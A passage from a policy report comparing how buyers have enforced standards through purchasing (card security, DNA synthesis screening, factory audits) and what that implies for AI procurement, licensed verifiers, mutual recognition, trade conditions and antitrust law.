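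The measure is strict, because a company that meets eleven of the twelve requirements counts as a failure. In 2014, an average of 60% of companies met each requirement, but only 20% met them all. The companies were also Verizon's own sample, which may have changed from year to year. Still, the rise to 2016 suggests that companies can improve under contractual pressure, and the later fall suggests that the pressure did not sustain the improvement.

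One reason is that assessors check compliance at particular moments, so a company can pass and then let its controls lapse, as Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance* explains. The US retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013. By the end of that year, hackers had stolen the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

Verizon's researchers also found that none of the breached companies they studied had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence that the standard prevents theft than it seems. If only a fifth of companies comply at any moment, most breached companies will be non-compliant even if the standard has no effect. Investigators are also likely to look harder for faults after a breach.

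The threat to cut off a shop may not be very believable either, since banks and card companies earn fees from its sales. A fine after a breach is easier to impose, but a company that doesn't expect to be hacked may not worry about it. Verizon blames the decline on a lack of long-term strategy and commitment from leaders. It sells advice on payment security, so it has an interest in that diagnosis.

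### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order could accidentally supply someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. Many therefore compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But screening costs money, and US law does not generally require it, so a careful supplier can lose business to a cheaper competitor.

In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that used research grants to influence suppliers of synthetic DNA. Laboratories with federal research funding would have to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers, reported suspicious requests and kept records. Any supplier that wanted to keep these laboratories as customers would have to comply, so the government did not need to regulate the suppliers.

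The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. The office missed its deadline, and no replacement had appeared by the start of 2026. Senators introduced a bill in early 2026 that would instead place the duty on suppliers.

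The policy did not last long enough for anyone to measure its effect, but an earlier experiment found a weakness in the screening it relied on. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at MIT, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six shipped them, including most of those that belonged to the industry's own screening group. Under the framework, suppliers would have declared their own compliance, so a laboratory could have bought only from suppliers that had done so and still used one whose screening was easy to evade.

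### Factory audits

Clothing brands began adopting codes of conduct for their suppliers in the 1990s, after campaigners exposed child labour and dangerous factories. A typical code limits working hours and requires safe conditions. The brand sends auditors to check, and can move its orders elsewhere if the factory fails the audit.

Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had produced only limited results (*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, 2007). Conditions improved more when Nike also helped suppliers to schedule work and raise quality. Part of the problem was the buyer's own behaviour, because a factory can't easily reduce overtime if the brand keeps changing its orders at the last minute.

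Auditors also differ in how much they report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, when the whole team was male, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. The researchers could not assign auditors to factories at random, but the results are consistent with the concern that familiarity with a factory and payment by the supplier make auditors lenient.

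An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that worry directly, although the audits there enforced pollution law and not a buyer's code. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers changed the system so that:

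- the plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other inspectors repeated some of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, which shows that honest audits can change conduct when a regulator might act on them. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed.

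Audits can also fail because they don't cover the relevant danger. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the garment factories inside, but they were checking working conditions, not whether the building was structurally sound.

After the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, more than 200 brands eventually signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. Brands had to offer terms that let factories afford repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. By 2018 the Accord reported that its factories had fixed more than four fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections. Most company codes had achieved much less, though the Accord measured its own results and had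 no comparison group.

Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Boudreau worked with a separate group of brands that bought from Bangladeshi factories. The study covered 84 suppliers, and the brands first enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees at a randomly chosen group of them. Those factories complied more with the law and became slightly safer by objective measures, with no sign of harm to their competitiveness. Because the factories were chosen at random, these modest improvements are hard to attribute to anything except the buyers' pressure.

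### How AI purchasing compares

Buyers had more success when they set a measurable requirement, had compliance checked independently, could credibly threaten to stop buying, and made up a large share of the market. No study has tested all four conditions together, and the cases were not a random sample, so the conditions are only a rough guide for AI buyers.

AI buyers can already measure some narrow requirements. A hospital can count how often a voice model mishears drug names, and an agency can check whether it received the seven-day notice in the GSA clause, once it knows about the change. Catastrophic risks are much harder to measure because there is no agreed pass mark. A buyer can still ask whether an outside examiner tested for them, but that measures effort rather than safety. Buyers could also repeat the mistake made at Rana Plaza by carefully auditing the wrong thing, such as a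 company's paperwork.

AI purchasing does worse on independence. Developers write their own system cards, and companies seeking the AIUC-1 certificate choose their own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Buyers could copy the Gujarat reform. If ten frontier developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, a government could collect the $10 million through a charge on its AI contracts, assign the auditors itself and pay others to repeat some of the tests.

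Auditing ten developers would also take far fewer people than certifying thousands of defence contractors, although each audit would be harder. If buyers instead demanded an audit of every AI agent a company uses, they could face a shortage of assessors, as the Pentagon did.

Buyers can sometimes credibly threaten to stop buying. GSA's clause lets agencies suspend a model, and the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. But many buyers are in a hurry to adopt AI, as the Pentagon is to find suppliers.

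Suppliers might also doubt that a condition will last. Suppose a developer must spend $6 million to meet a buyer's test and would earn $2.5 million a year from the resulting contracts. The developer would recover its spending if the condition and the contracts lasted three years, but it would do better to wait if it expected the buyer to drop the test after one. The suspension of CMMC and the order to rewrite the DNA framework both benefited suppliers that had waited, and GSA could drop its AI clause too.

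Most AI buyers' main weakness is their small share of the market. Card companies can set terms for nearly every shop that takes cards, and the brands in the Bangladesh Accord bought from a large part of the country's garment industry. But the Pentagon's contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's total revenue, and a single hospital or bank would usually matter even less.

The Californian cities also bought only a small share of new buildings, but suppliers could use their LEED training to win other clients. An AI buyer with a small share of the market might have a similar influence if it asks for something other customers want, such as an agent that resists hidden instructions in emails. Such a buyer is less likely to persuade a developer to pay for a test of whether its model helps people make weapons, because few of the developer's other customers would pay more for the result.

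## How can separate buyers and states be brought to ask for the same thing?

A hospital or bank that brings a developer little revenue has more influence if other buyers set the same condition. Sharing a test also reduces the number of assessments. If 50 buyers each designed their own safety test for the same five developers, the developers would have to go through 250 assessments, compared with five if all the buyers accepted one test.

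At $100,000 each, 250 assessments would cost $25 million. Five thorough audits at $1 million each would cost $5 million, so the buyers could share far better audits while they and the developers together saved $20 million. Partial agreement would also help. If the buyers formed five groups, each with its own test, there would be 25 assessments instead of 250.

Serious investigations are expensive enough that duplicating them matters. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, puts the cost of one METR inquiry at $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR was investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for the tokens. If fifty buyers each commissioned a separate inquiry at that price, the tokens would cost $20 million.

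Separate tests can catch flaws that a single shared test would miss. If each of 50 buyers ran an independent test with a 10% chance of finding a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be over 99%. A shared test with an 80% chance of finding the flaw would do worse. In practice, 50 questionnaires with similar questions are not independent, and a buyer that finds a flaw may not tell the others. Still, a bad shared test would mislead every buyer at once, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Buyers that share a test would therefore benefit from allowing extra tests and pooling their findings.

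### Shared contract terms

The simplest remedy is for buyers to copy the same contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies led by the city of San José, writes a vendor agreement with terms they can use for buying AI. It also provides the AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes its system, including how well it performs and where it works badly. A vendor can send the form it filled in for one city to the next. The coalition also keeps a registry of vendors' systems.

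The GovAI Coalition began in November 2023 with about 50 agencies and now has more than 3,000 members across over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). In April 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent non-profit, which can accept philanthropic funding.

However, an agency can belong to the coalition without using its templates. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* sets a goal of helping 100 agencies adopt them, far fewer than the number of agencies that now have members in the coalition. A coalition guide also invites agencies to "borrow, edit, and adopt" the templates, and every edit can bring back some of the fragmentation they were meant to remove.

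Some edits create more work for vendors than others. If one city wants notice of a model change within seven days and another within 30, the vendor can notify everyone within seven days. But if one city requires a test on its own residents' data and another requires a certificate from a particular auditor, the vendor has to do both.

A state could prevent this by making the terms compulsory. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed that state governments adopt standard AI clauses and require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract. It notes that some of these contracts last a decade or more, so a weak clause can do damage for a long time.

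Central purchasing would need even less agreement. In June 2026, California negotiated a deal that lets state agencies and local governments buy Anthropic's Claude at a discount (Maxwell, 2026, *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*). A safety term in a deal like that would cover every agency that bought through it. A small town would get the term without negotiating, but it would also lack any term the state had failed to ask for.

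### Licensed private verifiers

Common contract terms still leave each buyer to judge whether a vendor has kept its promises. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose handing that work to private regulators that a government licenses. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
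2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Each AI company must hire one of the licensed organisations, but may choose which, and may switch.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Besides inspecting, the licensed organisation could write detailed rules, collect fines and build software that monitors a company's systems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw money and engineers into this work, which governments struggle to do themselves. They also argue that elected governments should choose the goals, because questions such as what counts as fair hiring are not technical.

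The danger is that companies will choose whichever regulator is easiest to please. Hadfield and Clark want the private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency only, with the government holding all of them to the same outcome. Whether this works depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient regulator. Suppose leniency attracts clients worth an extra $2 million in profit, but a regulator that is caught loses a licence worth $20 million in future profits. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, so leniency is profitable. At 25%, the expected loss is $5 million, and the regulator would do better to be strict.

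A government could raise that chance by repeating a sample of the tests itself and by rewarding competitors who report cheating. Overseeing five or ten regulators should also be easier than overseeing 1,000 AI companies, but the government still has to pay for the oversight and act on it. Hadfield and Clark note that before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. They also cite the US aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

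Frontier AI is a hard case for this proposal because it has so few developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. Even with five developers and three regulators, one client could provide half of a regulator's income. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so left two developers with nobody to examine their next models. The proposal looks more promising for hiring tools or customer-service agents, which thousands of companies make or use.

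Catastrophic outcomes are also difficult to measure, because a government can't wait for biological attacks to happen and count them as it counts car accidents. For biological attacks, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help an attacker. The government would then need many of the scarce experts whom the private regulators were supposed to supply.

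Several American legislatures have considered a narrower version of the idea, in which an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) assesses AI systems but does not make the rules.

| Place | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813, signed 9 September 2026 | A state agency must set criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028; nobody has to hire one |
| California | AB 1405, signed the same day | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from doing audits |
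| Virginia | HB 797 and SB 384, signed April 2026 | Orders a study of an IVO system |
| Connecticut | Public Act 26-100 | Sets up a pilot programme for outside verification |
| Ohio | HB 628, as introduced | The Attorney General would license IVOs |
| US Congress | Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to use one twice a year |

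CIO Dive reported the signing of both California bills. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the details of AB 1405, and the group expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes IVOs, reports that Virginia's law passed by votes of 84–14 and 40–0, so the idea has support in both parties. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes Connecticut's pilot, and Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628* describes the Ohio bill.

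Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, lists audit duties in earlier versions of California's SB 53 and its law on companion chatbots, but neither final law included them. Technology trade groups had argued against another audit bill that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The bill SB 813 was meant to meet that objection by building the profession first. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The final law gives the work to an existing agency advised by working groups.

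The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a developer pay its own IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This keeps a developer from openly buying a verdict but not from replacing a strict IVO the next year, which is why the Gujarat experiment also stopped plants from choosing their auditors.

Since SB 813 is voluntary, developers need some other reason to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Hadfield and Freedman (who runs Fathom) explain in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that Ohio's bill would go further. A developer that submitted to verification would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise. This presumption would give developers a strong incentive to take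 part, but if the IVO were lenient, the presumption would also make it harder for victims to win cases they deserved to win.

Buyers could supply the incentive instead. A bank might require verification in its contracts, and an insurer might charge verified developers less. Fifty banks that named the same class of licensed verifier would avoid most of the 250 assessments, even if they agreed on nothing else.

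### Mutual recognition

Licensing could become fragmented too. If California, Ohio and Virginia each licensed their own IVOs, a developer might need three verifiers for one model. Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts assessments that another has approved. SB 813 already moves toward this by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company obtained to meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere. An Illinois audit might therefore be enough for some purposes in California.

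The authorities don't have to adopt the same rules. Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with seven private regulators of facial recognition, which use three different methods to check that the technology treats demographic groups fairly.

| Regulators | Method | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit the training data | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Test the system's results statistically | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
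| 7 | Ask a panel of people to judge cases | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries after dealing with only one regulator, even if each country sets a different target for fairness. A company that hires regulator 7 has to stay out of country B or pay for a second assessment. Each country keeps control of its own law and can withdraw its acceptance later.

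Medical device regulation shows that this can work, but that it can take decades. Hadfield and Clark write that governments began trying to harmonise their device rules in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. But regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States now run a Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one visit by an approved private auditor covers the requirements of all five countries. The European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not cover every EU member until 2019.

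No agreement in force appears to oblige countries to accept one another's safety assessments of frontier models. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act would let assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU certify high-risk systems, but it does not cover general-purpose models, which need no such certificate. In 2023 Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk" that matches the items in their AI frameworks. It helps a company use one set of documents for both, but neither government has to accept the other's result. Within the United States, California's SB 53 lets the state designate an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, so that one report could serve both governments.

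Few countries require developers to evaluate their models, so most have little to recognise yet. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost every public evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings, and that three quarters of the binding laws and rules did not define general-purpose AI. It is hard for two authorities to accept each other's assessments of general-purpose AI if one of them has not defined it.

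The main objection to mutual recognition is that a developer could take its model to the most lenient authority in the group and then sell it everywhere. Members can limit this by inspecting one another's regulators, repeating some assessments and suspending a member that falls short. They would also have to share confidential test results, which governments may refuse to do if the results describe how to carry out a cyberattack.

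Countries with small regulators could still benefit greatly. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments let a developer into their market if a verifier licensed anywhere in a trusted network has approved it. Kenya, for example, could require such approval without building its own testing laboratory. But unless it asked for an additional test, it would depend on verifiers that had never considered how a model performs in Swahili.

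### Trade conditions

Mutual recognition attracts countries that already want to regulate. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed a way to put pressure on the others. They call it jurisdictional certification:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. A new International AI Organisation examines each state's oversight. It certifies states, and leaves them to regulate their own companies.
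3. Certified states ban imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified states.
4. They may also stop selling uncertified states the specialised chips and other inputs that AI needs.

A state could lose its own certificate if it did not enforce the bans. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The US aviation regulator also assesses foreign governments, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to the United States. Those airlines therefore have a reason to demand a better regulator at home.

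Some parts of the plan would be easier to verify than others. Inspectors could read a country's laws, count its regulator's staff and check how it had handled past incidents. A secret training run would be much harder to find, especially if the government was hiding it. Customs officers could not tell by looking at a machine part whether an uncertified model had designed it. Stopping a cloud host from offering the model itself would be more practical.

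Trade law would not necessarily prevent the bans. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between countries, but allow exceptions for measures that protect life, health or national security. The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States won in 2001, after it had begun to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and had made more effort to negotiate.

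An AI ban would therefore be safer from legal challenge if any state could qualify and choose its own method of oversight. Many AI products are services and come under a separate agreement with similar exceptions. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a state that lost at the first stage could block the ruling by appealing.

Hold-outs are a bigger problem than trade law. Suppose a country's developers earn $10 billion a year in profit from exports, and proper oversight would cost them $1 billion. If 30% of that profit comes from certified states, staying out would cost $3 billion, so the country should join. If only 5% does, staying out would cost $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost of oversight.

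The ban would also hurt the states that impose it. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so a group that included neither country would cut its own hospitals and companies off from the best products. Its members would probably grant exemptions. The plan looks believable only if at least one of those two countries joins, and the International AI Organisation does not exist. A country could also get a certificate by passing strict laws it did not enforce, so the organisation would have to be willing to deny certificates to powerful members.

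*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests that one country could, without a treaty, offer businesses a tax credit of perhaps 10% for buying AI that has passed a safety certification. Arbel compares this with American tax breaks for energy-efficient products, which led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign what they sold. The credit could likewise lead foreign AI developers to seek certification.

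The credit could be expensive for what it achieves. If American businesses spent $5 billion a year on one developer's certified models, the government would give up $500 million in tax. It could instead pay for a $1 million audit directly, but the audit alone would not give the developer a reason to fix what the auditors found. The credit also does nothing about people who want an unsafe model.

### What competition law allows

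Private buyers who want the same test cannot always legally agree to require it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Ten banks that each decide separately to buy only certified AI agents have made no agreement, but if they promise one another to reject uncertified vendors, a vendor that loses business could accuse them of a group boycott. If the vendor won, it could recover three times its losses.

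Good intentions are not enough to win such a case. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let companies decide that competition itself is unsafe. Courts are more lenient towards joint standards, which can help buyers compare products, but the standards must be set fairly. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a maker of steel electrical conduit could be liable for packing a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with its own supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. AI developers that used a certification committee to exclude a competitor would run a similar risk.

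Insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law where states regulate their business. It lets them share data on losses and draft common policy wording, but it does not cover boycotts. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a case proceed against insurers accused of using a boycott to force changes in the Insurance Services Office's standard policies. Insurers could therefore publish common wording for an AI safety clause with less legal risk than if they agreed to refuse cover to every developer that rejected it.

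Two climate-finance alliances show that a legal threat can be enough to end cooperation. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance promised to reduce the emissions from the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general questioned whether the alliance was legal, and many more members left. It disbanded in April 2024. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended in October 2025, after the largest US banks had withdrawn. No court had found either alliance illegal, though political hostility to climate policy probably also contributed to the departures and closures.

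In November 2024 Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in August 2025. An insurer or fund that expects to gain $1 million a year from a joint AI safety condition might reasonably drop it if it carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $50 million.

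AI developers that agreed to slow down together could face a similar claim. If their leaders only called publicly for slower development, a customer who sued would have to show that the companies had an agreement, and similar public statements are not normally enough to show one. But a developer's lawyers might still advise it to say less.

Companies can still do a good deal within the law, although the details of each case matter.

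| Conduct | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each buyer decides alone to require the same public certificate | Lawful |
| Competitors write a voluntary test through an open process, and each decides whether to use it | Usually lawful |
| Competitors jointly ask a legislature to make the test compulsory | Protected, even if the law would hurt other companies |
| A government requires the test in its own contracts | Largely protected |
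| Buyers or insurers agree to refuse every developer without the certificate | Risky |
| Developers agree among themselves to delay their models | Very risky |

Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before they carry it out. They have less general guidance than before, because the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The European Commission, by contrast, set out in 2023 when competitors may agree on sustainability standards. Its conditions include open and voluntary participation.

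A state can reduce the legal risk by bringing competitors together itself. SB 813 requires California's working groups on verification to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers can advise the state on what makes a good test, and each buyer can then decide separately whether to require it. The engineers would still need to keep prices and release dates out of the discussion.
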